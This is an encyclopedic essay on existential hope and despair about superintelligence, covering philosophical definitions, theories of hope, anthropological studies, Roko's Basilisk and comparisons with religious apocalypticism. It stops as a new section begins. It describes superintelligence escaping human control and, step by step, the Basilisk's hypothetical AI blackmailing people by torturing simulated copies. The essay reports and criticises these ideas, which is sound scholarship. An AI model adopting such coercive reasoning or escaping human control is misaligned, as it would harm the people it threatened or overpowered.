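# Existential hope and existential despair about superintelligence and the singularity

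## What are existential hope and existential despair?

Existential hope and existential despair are feelings about the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will end human life as people know it. A person with existential hope wants this transition to lead to a far better existence and thinks it may. A person in existential despair feels that the transition will destroy humanity or ruin human life, and that nobody can do much about it. Philosophers also use "existential hope" as a technical term for the chance, independent of anyone's feelings, of an event that would greatly raise the value of the future.

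The predictions concern superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. People who expect it often reason that AI systems able to do AI research would build better successors, which would do the research even faster. The singularity is the predicted point after which such change becomes too fast or too deep for people today to foresee. Some expect a superintelligence to cause human extinction, because it would pursue its own goals and humans could no longer stop it. Others expect it to end disease, ageing and poverty, and some look forward to a posthuman future. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, that has changed so much that the word "human" may no longer apply. It might be a person whose mind runs on a computer, or an AI system that has taken humanity's place.

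The same event could be both human extinction and the start of a posthuman future. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the disappearance of Homo sapiens need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Evolution, genetic enhancement or AI might replace humanity with another kind of being, and on her view what matters is whether these successors have the intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel) that made humans special. Someone who cares about humans in particular may find no comfort in that, so two people who agree about what will happen in the coming century may still disagree about whether to dread it.

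Forecasts of the timing differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and 2050 as the likely year if so. To qualify, a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. By August the AI Futures Project had moved its dates slightly earlier and stated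 that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The automated coder is a lesser milestone than the Institute's general intelligence, so the two-decade gap between the forecasts is not purely a disagreement about speed.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance to an effect comparable to electricity's, 24% to one comparable to agriculture's and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so the 11% could include both the best and the worst futures.

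People often summarize their fears about AI as p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One person's 20% may refer to extinction by 2040 and another's to any permanent loss of human control at any date, so comparing the figures means little until both people explain what they count as doom. P(doom) also doesn't describe how good the other outcomes would be. With a p(doom) of 20%, the remaining 80% could include anything from paradise to a slightly richer version of the present.

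### Existential hope as a chance

The technical sense of existential hope grew out of an attempt to define its opposite, existential risk, which is the risk of an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) asked what should count as such a catastrophe. They tested the simplest answer, extinction, against a scenario in which a totalitarian regime takes over the earth, watches everyone and makes rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. Defining the catastrophe as extinction places it at the eruption, although most of the damage came when the regime took hold.

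Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, had already proposed a wider definition that includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. Under this definition, if a regime takes over and humanity has no chance of escape, the catastrophe occurs at the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then considered a second regime, from which humanity has a slight chance of escape. If this takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. If it doesn't count, the definition excludes the kind of event that people have the same reasons to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that this problem arises because potential comes in degrees.

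"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines both terms using expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which expected value is much higher than before. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe", from the Greek for "good" and for a sudden turn, to describe the unexpected rescue at the end of a fairy tale.

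To illustrate the second regime with invented numbers, suppose that a good future is worth 100, every other future is worth 0, and the chance of a good future starts at 50%.

| Situation | Expected value | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the regime | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | |
| The regime takes power and leaves one chance in ten of a return to the old odds | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | A loss of nine tenths: an existential catastrophe |
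| Humanity escapes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | A tenfold gain: an existential eucatastrophe |
| Alternatively, the chance of escape disappears | 0 | A loss of all that remained: a second existential catastrophe |

Escape counts as a eucatastrophe even though it only returns humanity to where it started, because the definition compares the moments just before and just after an event. An event can also be a eucatastrophe even if nobody is there to hope for it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life on earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have enormously increased the expected value of the planet's future.

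The definition leaves some things open. "Value" means whatever people care about and want in the world, so people who disagree about ethics will disagree about which events qualify. Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. She also spends much of her paper on which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves shows that using a person's own degrees of confidence instead would be awkward, because a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone far gloomier about humanity's prospects and would then count as an existential catastrophe. She leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports, which, like objective probabilities, don't depend on anyone's mood.

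Suppose a person assigns a 20% probability to extinction, 30% to a flourishing future and 50% to something much like the present. If these outcomes are worth 0, 100 and 10, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 35. Extinction would eliminate all of that value, and flourishing would nearly triple it. If her probabilities are right, the world contains a 20% existential risk and a 30% existential hope, and both are large. She could hold these probabilities and feel cheerful or terrified, or rarely think about them.

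Large risk and large hope generally go together, as Greaves shows with a simple model. Suppose the future is worth 100 if we develop AI that reliably serves human interests and 10 if we don't. If success and failure are equally likely, the expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would subtract 45, so each outcome changes the total by about four fifths, and any action that makes success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If the chance of success is 95%, the expected value is already 95.5. Failure would still destroy about nine tenths of that, but success would add less than 5 and no longer count as a eucatastrophe, so a future that is almost sure to go well holds very little existential hope in the technical sense.

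Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguished work that averts specific threats, which reduces existential risk, from work that prepares the world for whatever obstacles come, which they described as increasing existential hope. Greaves finds the link between preparation and hope obscure, because if the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them is a general way of reducing risk. She leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can do much to bring about.

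### Existential hope and despair as feelings

When the 2015 paper appeared, a reader objected in an online forum that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair, not of existential risk. A co-author agreed but kept the term, saying that English has no ordinary word for the chance of a good thing. The objection had some merit, because in the anthropology of AI, which includes fieldwork on how people talk about the end of the human era, "existential hope" is used as the opposite of existential despair and refers to a feeling.

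When "existential" describes these feelings, it refers to existence, as in "existential risk", and has little to do with the philosophy of Sartre and Camus. The hope is for a far better existence after the transition, and it often goes beyond the survival of humans as they are now. Some who hold it want technology to remake human minds and bodies, and would consider the result progress even if it were no longer human. The despair combines an expectation of ruin with a sense that people can do little to prevent it.

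People can feel hope even when what they hope for is very unlikely. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms, and its members go on hoping for the rest of their lives. Their hope is reasonable on the evidence they have, but there is almost no chance of escape. If the secret came out, they would presumably despair. On the reading Greaves prefers, however, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and the members would only be learning about it later.

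### What it takes to hope

On the standard philosophical account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hoping for an outcome means desiring it and believing that it is possible but not certain. Nearly all versions of this account allow the probability to be arbitrarily low, but they differ over what "possible" means. R. S. Downie, in 1963, required that the outcome be physically possible. J. P. Day, in 1969, required only that the person think it has some probability, however small. Suppose someone wants her mind copied into a computer, but physics or biology rules this out. Read strictly, Downie's wording implies that she was never hoping for it, while Day would say she hopes for it as long as she gives it any chance.

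Certainty rules out hope on this account. A believer who is sure that the singularity will bring paradise awaits it rather than hoping for it, and someone whose p(doom) is 100% can wish for survival but not hope for it. The account seems to count almost everyone in between as hoping. David Hume's older theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, has a similar consequence. Hume thought that the mind switches quickly between picturing an uncertain event happening and picturing it not happening. Each picture leaves some joy or grief behind, and the mixture is hope if joy prevails and fear if grief does. On that view, people cannot help hoping, at least a little, for any good outcome they are unsure about.

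Here the standard account runs into difficulty with despair. Imagine two engineers who want equally badly for humanity to survive superintelligence, and who both put the chance at 5%. One of them hopes and the other despairs. Both satisfy the two conditions, so the conditions cannot be all there is to hope. Ariel Meirav pressed this objection in 2009. Philosophers have proposed various further ingredients that might tell the two engineers apart:

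- Luc Bovens had already proposed, in 1999, that the hopeful person also pictures the outcome in her mind. Critics answer that a despairing person can picture it just as vividly.
- Andrew Chignell places the difference in attention. The hopeful engineer is disposed to dwell on the 5% as a real possibility, and the despairing one on how improbable it is.
- Meirav himself thinks that the difference lies in how each regards the outside force on which the outcome depends, such as nature, fate or God. Those who see that force as good hope, and those who do not despair.

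Meirav's proposal fits much of the talk about AI, where the outside force is usually a handful of companies and governments, and trust in them varies widely. It also has counterexamples. People who buy lottery tickets hope to win without thinking that luck is on their side, and people under unjust governments still hope for justice. An engineer might distrust every AI company and still hope. None of these answers is generally accepted, but it is hard to deny the objection that two people can report the same p(doom), want the same thing, and feel quite differently about it.

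Psychologists have defined hope differently. In Charles Snyder's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most influential in the field, people have hope when they believe they can reach their goals and see ways to do so. Existential despair, with its conviction that little can help, is close to the absence of both. Snyder's definition fits goals that a person can pursue herself better than it fits the fate of a species. Most people who hope that superintelligence will go well have no way to bring that about themselves, but they still count as hoping on the philosophers' account.

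Hoping for a singularity is also complicated because, by definition, nobody can foresee what lies beyond it, and it is unclear how one can desire an outcome one cannot describe. The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes how the Crow nation's traditional way of life became impossible on the reservations, and how the Crow lost with it the terms in which they had understood a good life. He argues that they could still have "radical hope", the sense that something good would emerge for which they did not yet have the words. Some hope for a posthuman future seems to be of this kind. It does not fit easily into an account of hope as desire plus belief, because there is no definite outcome to desire or believe in.

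### Neighbouring states of mind

Optimism is the expectation that things will go well, but a person can hope for an outcome they think unlikely. A researcher who gives humanity a one in ten chance of surviving superintelligence, and who spends her career working towards that outcome, is hopeful without being optimistic. Wishful thinking is judging an outcome to be more likely because one wants it. Arthur Schopenhauer distrusted hope because he thought it makes what people wish for look probable. But a man with an incurable disease who reads that AI may find a cure can hope for one while judging its likelihood by the evidence. He is thinking wishfully only if he judges a cure more likely because he longs to live.

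Pessimism is also a forecast, and people can act on a bad forecast. A civil servant who thinks an AI disaster is more likely than not, but spends her days drafting rules that might prevent it, is a pessimist. She would be in despair if she came to see this work as pointless.

On Hume's account, fear requires an uncertain outcome, as hope does, which is why people so often feel both. A mother who fears that AI will leave her son without a future also hopes that it will not, so she may ask what he should study. If she were in despair, she would see little point in asking. Anxiety does not need such a definite object. A student who sleeps badly after every release of a new AI model, but cannot say what she thinks will happen, is anxious rather than in despair, because someone in despair could say exactly what she expects.

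Grief is a response to loss. An illustrator may grieve for the trade she has lost to image generators and still believe that humanity as a whole will do well. Grief can also come before the loss, as when a couple mourn the grandchildren they no longer expect to have, and then it is hard to tell from despair. The couple grieve over what those lives would have been worth, and they also despair if they feel that nothing anyone could do would bring those lives about.

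## Do these feelings repeat religious expectations of the end?

Many religious believers have expected the present order to end soon and a radically different one to follow, an outlook scholars call apocalypticism. Although "apocalypse" means a disaster in everyday English, early Christians looked forward to the end because they believed God would overthrow their oppressors, create a perfect world and raise the righteous from the dead in new bodies. People who expect superintelligence also speak of an approaching end, followed by ruin or paradise. Several scholars of religion think this resemblance is not a coincidence, and some critics treat it as a reason to doubt forecasts about superintelligence.

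In a 2019 study, the anthropologist Beth Singler compared a hopeful group with a despairing one. She had presented the material the year before at a conference on AI and the apocalypse in Bedford, England. Geraci and Robinson (2019) recount in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the lawn outside had belonged to the Panacea Society, a religious community whose last member died in 2012, still expecting to live there forever with Jesus. She believed it was the original Garden of Eden.

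Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". She looks for occasions when people express fear, describes the forms it takes, and asks what in their culture has shaped it.

### A conference about ending suffering

Singler's example of hope was a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university. Transhumanists want technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, suffering and death. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the event. Its Facebook group had 681 members, but she counted 50 to 60 people on the busier day, with about four men to every woman. Most were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. She took part in the discussions and sat with the newcomers when the audience split into groups by how much they knew about the society.

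The society hoped to find, by reason alone, a rule that could guide every other ethical decision. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, urged the audience to concentrate on "phasing out suffering". He argued that evolution had left humans greedy and discontented, and that new technologies could remake them to be happier from birth. When people brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel in which a drug keeps the lower castes content, E answered that Huxley had described a stagnant society, whereas truly happier people would be more active and less submissive. The discussion then turned to life beyond the earth, with speakers treating the earth as disposable, and to descendants who might not be recognisably human.

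Singler saw a religious pattern in the transhumanists' hopes. They expected technology to intervene in history, as early Christians had expected God to do, and to give people new bodies that would not die. When she told the newcomers' group that the society's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, the group's members strongly denied it. She thinks transhumanists may draw on religious language without noticing.

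Singler also found anxiety beneath the hope. E called ending suffering an urgent duty and told his listeners, many of them at the start of academic careers, that they should not just write journal articles. Singler reads such hopes as a judgment on humans as they are now, since a person who longs for cleverer, kinder and longer-lived humans is presumably troubled by the present kind. That seems right, but people can be dissatisfied without being anxious, as a doctor who wants to eradicate malaria may be. Singler reports what the speakers argued and does not report asking anyone how they felt, so her evidence that the hopeful are dissatisfied is much stronger than her evidence that they are anxious.

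### Roko's Basilisk

Singler's example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for "refining the art of human rationality". Its members discuss at length how to make a future superintelligence safe, a problem Yudkowsky also works on. In July 2010 a member who called himself Roko posted an argument that became notorious as Roko's Basilisk. It was named after a mythical reptile that can kill with a glance, because the argument was supposed to endanger anyone who read it.

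The argument depends on an unusual theory of rational choice. In a simple game, two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the standard theory recommends it. But if the players are identical copies of one computer program, they will make the same choice, and following the standard theory gets them $1 each when they could have had $10. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which each copy takes this link into account and cooperates. The copies don't need to communicate, and they could even live centuries apart.

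LessWrong's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, explains how Roko turned this theory into a threat. The steps below come from that account, with a detail about simulation added from Singler's version.

1. Suppose that people one day build a superintelligence whose goal is to do what humanity, after reflection and moral progress, would want.
2. Such an AI could prevent enormous suffering, so it would want to have come into existence as early as possible.
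3. People living before it could have brought it about sooner by giving money to the cause. Some would have given more if they had feared punishment for not giving.
4. The AI cannot send a threat into the past. But a person who understood its reasoning well enough could work out that it was going to punish those who held back, and this prediction would frighten her just as a threat would.
5. The prediction can only be correct if the AI really does punish people. An AI that followed something like timeless decision theory might do so, even though the punishment would come too late to change anyone's behaviour.
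6. The AI could punish even the dead, by running simulations of them and tormenting the copies.
7. A person who has never thought of any of this cannot respond to the threat, so the AI gains nothing by punishing her. The reader who has just followed the argument is a better target.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with that goal. Many retellings leave this out, and the editors of RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's programme when he was attacking it.

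Most members who replied rejected the argument, mostly at the fifth step. By the time the AI exists, people will already have donated or not, so punishing anyone would waste resources. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. Defenders of timeless decision theory can't dismiss the step as quickly, because the theory sometimes recommends keeping a commitment that no longer brings any benefit. But that requires each side to know the other's reasoning in great detail, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried. He also held that a sensible agent has a policy of ignoring all such blackmail, which leaves the blackmailer no reason to attempt it.

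Yudkowsky had been less calm in 2010, when he called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, deleted the post and the whole discussion beneath it, and banned the subject from the forum for several years. He said he did this to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. In another comment he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers, which would justify removing it even if, as he hoped, everything in it was false. The known evidence of damage is thin. Roko had mentioned one anonymous person at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares, and later wrote that he himself wished he had never come across these ideas.

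Yudkowsky later explained more fully on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He wrote that he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it. He also thought that some untested variant of the idea might conceivably be dangerous, and he saw no reason to leave the post up since nobody could benefit from reading any of them. By then the affair was embarrassing him and the site, so he had a motive to give this account. But it is consistent with his angry comment of 2010, in which he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger.

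The ban made the Basilisk famous. Journalists and critics inferred that the forum's members believed in it, and members could not correct them on their own site. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* calls the idea's supposed hold over the community a mythology and puts much of the blame on the moderators.

### How many readers were afraid?

The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports the results of a questionnaire answered by 3,083 readers of LessWrong and related sites between March and May 2016. Singler took her figures on the forum's membership from the same survey. About 73% of those who answered the question knew what the Basilisk was. When asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 5% said yes, 23% said yes but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 72% said no.

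In one survey, 9% of respondents said they had at some point felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk, and another 12% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents were also asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
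| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

Only 331 people reported anxiety, yet 804 gave a length of time, so many must have spent a minute on the problem without feeling what they would call anxiety. Respondents with anxiety disorders, and especially those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, were much more likely to have been anxious about the Basilisk. Most readers who felt anything found it briefly unpleasant, but a handful suffered for months or years.

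The survey was taken six years after the post, and people the Basilisk had driven away from the forum were less likely to take part. Many respondents also had little to do with LessWrong by then. Only 13% of those asked about their reading were regular readers of the site, compared with 64% for *Slate Star Codex*, Scott Alexander's blog, which was popular in the same circles. The survey didn't measure how people who read the post in July 2010 felt at the time, but its results make it hard to treat the Basilisk as the community's characteristic fear.

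Critics had also accused Yudkowsky's institute of profiting from the fear. Singler notes that one might compare donations made out of such fear to the indulgences that medieval Christians bought to escape punishment for sin. Survey respondents who believed in the Basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated, but they made up only 5% of respondents and had given $6,601, about 5% of the money donated. The survey's analyst suspected that people who can worry about the Basilisk tend to worry about AI in general, and donate for that reason.

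### Minds where people do not expect them

Singler also proposes that AI frightens people as "mind out of place", because they sense a mind where they do not expect one. The phrase adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as "matter out of place": soil is unremarkable in a flowerbed but disgusting on a dinner plate. Douglas used the idea to explain why societies surround some things with taboos. The Basilisk is an extreme case of mind out of place, since it seems to threaten people now although it does not exist yet. Ghosts and Frankenstein's monster disturb people in a similar way, by crossing the line between the living and the dead.

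She also gives milder examples. In October 2018 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. People on Twitter responded with jokes, expressions of fear and references to Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and someone who had watched a whole game wrote that he was now scared. The match took place during the transhumanist conference, where one speaker was delighted because he had won a bet on when a machine would first do this.

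The proposal alone can't explain why the speaker was delighted and the viewer frightened, since both had seen the same mind turn up in the same unexpected place. The proposal also fits some fears better than others. A person who perceives no mind in an AI system may still fear that it will help someone build a biological weapon. If "mind out of place" were the main source of dread, people should grow calmer as they get used to talking machines, even if the machines become more dangerous.

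Two cases can't establish how common either feeling is, and Singler does not claim that they do. The cases also differ in more than hope and despair. One was a meeting in a closed room, where she could ask questions. The other was a public forum that she only read, so she could not ask people whether they were joking or whether they were still afraid the next morning. People on the forum also expressed hope. Yudkowsky was working to build a friendly superintelligence, and some members expected one to bring human flourishing.

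The choice of the Basilisk is harder to defend. Most people who fear superintelligence expect it to be indifferent to them and to destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal. The Basilisk punishes individuals out of benevolence toward humanity. Its potential victims can also escape punishment by giving money, whereas despair implies that nothing would help. The Basilisk illustrates well how religious fear can reappear among people who reject religion, but it reveals little about the ordinary dread of extinction.

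Some members noticed the religious likeness themselves, saying at the time that they had already met the Basilisk in Sunday school, as the God who punishes sinners. Others compared it to the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is prudent to live as though God exists, even if one doubts it, because eternal happiness is at stake. Singler had already examined this debt to older religious arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). In the 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without any. Most of the nonreligious respondents could therefore have picked up religious patterns of thought at home, though the figures can't show that they did.

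### Apocalyptic AI and its ancestors

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the likeness to religious expectations in most detail in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular science, especially books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both predicted that computers would improve exponentially until AI equalled and then far surpassed human intelligence. They expected people to keep up by moving their minds into machines, and the new civilization to spread across the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire".

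Geraci compared these books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation, and concluded that the newer books had borrowed their structure from the ancient texts. The two groups correspond roughly as follows.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | The faithful live under oppression | Bodies die and biological minds learn slowly |
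| What guarantees the change | God | Evolution |
| The new world | The kingdom of God | A universe of computation |
| The new body | Resurrection in a glorified body | A mind uploaded into a machine |
| The two stages | Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years, and then God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem | Technology makes the earth a paradise, and then machines replace biological life |

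The last row is Geraci's best evidence of borrowing. Almost anyone who imagines a better world will imagine it without death, but there is no obvious reason why it should come in two stages. He built the comparison on a small number of authors, though, all of them hopeful. (Syed Mustafa Ali also objects that it leaves out race and colonialism.)

*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012), by the sociologist James Hughes, traces transhumanist ideas back to Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis*, in which scientists work to cure disease, prolong life and create new species. Eighteenth-century writers such as Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin thought that reason might eventually defeat death, and Diderot imagined intelligent machines and many kinds of posthuman. In the 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that people would choose their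 own genetic traits, and the physicist J. D. Bernal predicted that they would colonize space in bodies that were part machine. Transhumanist organizations appeared in the late 1980s and 1990s, and Hughes describes Singularitarians, his term for people who expect a singularity, as a millennialist sect that split off from them. Millennialists expect an age of peace and plenty to begin soon, as some Christians expect the thousand-year reign of Jesus.

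Hughes finds the elect and the damned in this sect too. He thinks most of its members expect that they and other well-connected technologists will merge with the superintelligence, while Moravec warned that humans who stay too long on earth may be eaten by their neighbours. Since 2008, Hughes has called Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" for hoping that a small group of programmers could build a machine to save humanity, which he considers magical thinking. Hughes takes part in this quarrel as a left-wing transhumanist, and in the article he blames the Singularitarians and their libertarian allies for taking over the movement's main organization.

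Hughes's history also weakens the case that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed their hopes from Christianity. He regards the wish for a transformed body in a transformed society as ancient and common to many cultures. In a Buddhist text about the coming Buddha, for instance, people will live for 80,000 years in a kingdom without war or want. If so many traditions arrived at these hopes, Moravec and Kurzweil might have done so without Christianity too.

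Transhumanists disagree about the comparison. Kurzweil included a joking picture of himself as a street prophet in one of his books. The Mormon Transhumanist Association welcomes the comparison and expects technology to help fulfil Mormon prophecy. Most Singularitarians, according to Hughes, reject it angrily. He reproduces a list that one of them had apparently added to Wikipedia, which distinguishes the singularity from the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. According to the list, humans cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, believers have no special privilege, and nobody takes revenge on doubters.

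### The argument from religious form

Some critics use the likeness to argue that people should not believe the predictions. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money), makes one version of this case. Its author was 95% confident that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that this lowers their credibility at least somewhat, but was unsure by how much. A stronger version, which would explain the belief away entirely, runs like this:

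1. Predictions that AI will end the world or transform it have the same structure as religious predictions of the end, and they arose in the same culture.
2. Religious predictions of the end come from human needs and not from evidence about the future.
3. When beliefs share a structure and a culture, they probably have the same source.
4. So the predictions about AI probably come from need and not from evidence.
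5. A belief that comes from need gives nobody a reason to expect what it predicts.

The first premise fits hope much better than despair. Kurzweil's readers can look forward to a new world and a new body. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone expects no saved remnant and no New Jerusalem, and shares little with the early Christians beyond the belief that the present world is about to end. Yet the student used the argument against a fear. Toby Ord, who helped to define existential hope, had estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, compared with 0.1% from climate change. The student thought that religious narratives had inflated the figure for AI.

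To support the second premise, critics point to the comfort such beliefs offer. Noreen Herzfeld (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that groups expecting salvation have flourished in times of social stress because they promise a solution from outside. Predictions of doom can also be comforting. Russell P. Johnson, a scholar of religion, writes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that some Christians find speculation about the end reassuring because it reminds them of God's power and that they are on his side. Singler also suggests that feeling able to tell where AI is heading may reassure people, even when what they foresee makes them despair. These explanations are plausible, but none of these writers measured how much comfort the beliefs provide, or whether people would drop them if they stopped being comforting.

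The failures of past predictions give the second premise firmer support, though less than one might think. As the student's essay acknowledges, nobody could be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so we would see no successes however great the danger had been. Predictions of events that people could have survived, such as the return of Jesus on a certain day, are a fairer test, and all of them have failed.

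The argument depends most on its third premise, and climate change shows the problem with it. The student wanted to trust climate scientists and distrust the AI forecasters. One commenter, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, replied that parts of the environmental movement are strongly apocalyptic and that researchers have compared them to religious sects. The student answered that climate change is gradual, while the AI apocalypse, like the religious one, is sudden. But people believe climate scientists because their models have worked. The essay cites a review of 17 models from 1970 to 2000, all of which correctly projected warming, and ten of which also matched its observed rate. If good evidence can justify believing a prediction that sounds apocalyptic, then how the prediction sounds matters only until someone has looked at the evidence.

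Even if the critics are right about where the belief comes from, it could still be true. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI, and then hears a well-known researcher warn of one. If she is inclined to expect the apocalypse and would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, it tells him nothing new and he should stay at 10%. Suppose instead that there was a 90% chance she would warn him if the danger was real and a 30% chance if it was not. Her warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so his odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the argument from religious form succeeded completely, it would show that her testimony is not evidence of danger. It would give him no reason to go below 10%, and it would not weaken any argument or experiment she could show him.

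The warnings are also mostly conditional. In his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky urges people not to build superintelligence. This seems quite unlike an appointed day of judgement, but Johnson points out that religious prophets also use an "if", since they usually promise that at least some people will be spared if they are faithful. Believers' faithfulness decides whether they are saved when the end comes, whereas in Yudkowsky's warning human choices decide whether the end comes at all. Human choices can also prevent the destruction foretold in some biblical prophecies, such as Jonah's warning to Nineveh, which God spared after its people repented.

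A conditional warning is harder to refute, because if people heed it, nobody finds out whether it was right. Hopeful predictions tend to be less conditional, which makes them look far more like prophecy than the warnings do. According to Hughes, most Singularitarians think that technology will bring about the singularity whatever people do, and Kurzweil holds that wars and depressions have not slowed the trends he relies on.

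Singler treats stories about an AI apocalypse as moral commentary on human nature and present society, and asks how they affect the people who tell them. She does not make the argument from religious form, and her conclusions would hold whether or not the forecasts came true. Whether hope and fear distort people's estimates is a question for psychology.

### When the date passes

People often say that believers cling more tightly to a prophecy after it fails. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group near Chicago led by Dorothy Martin, who announced that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Their observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers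 who had waited together kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily admit that it was false, but can feel better about it if other people come to believe it too.

In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using recently unsealed archival papers. He concluded that the group had been seeking converts well before December 1954, and that after the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group stopped seeking converts and broke up. He also found that the original researchers had interfered heavily. They had invented psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had precipitated the events in the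 book's climax. Kelly argues that they knew the book's central claims were false. Martin did go on to lead another religious group, so she had not given up all her beliefs. But even without Kelly's findings, one small group full of undercover researchers is weak evidence for a general law about how believers behave.

Other failures have ended differently. William Miller's followers in the United States expected Jesus to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many gave up, while others founded new churches, including the Seventh-day Adventists. In AI research, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government in 1973 that most workers in the field felt let down by the previous 25 years. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended quietly in 1992, after the government had spent $850 million on it. After such disappointments, funding and interest usually declined, and ambitious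 promises returned only once the field recovered. The student's essay cites these episodes as evidence that AI researchers habitually overpromise, but its examples stop in 1992. When a commenter listed more recent systems that had exceeded forecasts, beginning with AlphaGo, the student conceded that they made the risk from AI somewhat more credible.

Festinger's theory applies only to beliefs specific enough for events to refute them, and many beliefs about superintelligence are not that specific. Roko's Basilisk has no predicted date, and someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 20% will not be proved wrong if humanity survives past 2040, because she thought survival was more likely.

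Forecasters who give dates tend to revise those dates before they arrive. A critic may see this as the endless postponement of a failed prophecy, while a forecaster may see it as the proper response to new evidence. The direction of the changes helps to distinguish the two, because a prophet avoiding refutation would only move the date later. In 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for an automated coder slightly earlier, which means its forecasters could be proved wrong sooner.

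## What do the hopeful hope for?

People who look forward to advanced AI want different things from it. A woman who hopes that AI will cure her father needs it to arrive soon and to stay under human control. A man who hopes to leave his body for a computer needs much more, including some assurance that the copy would still be him. Most of these hopes fall into four kinds.

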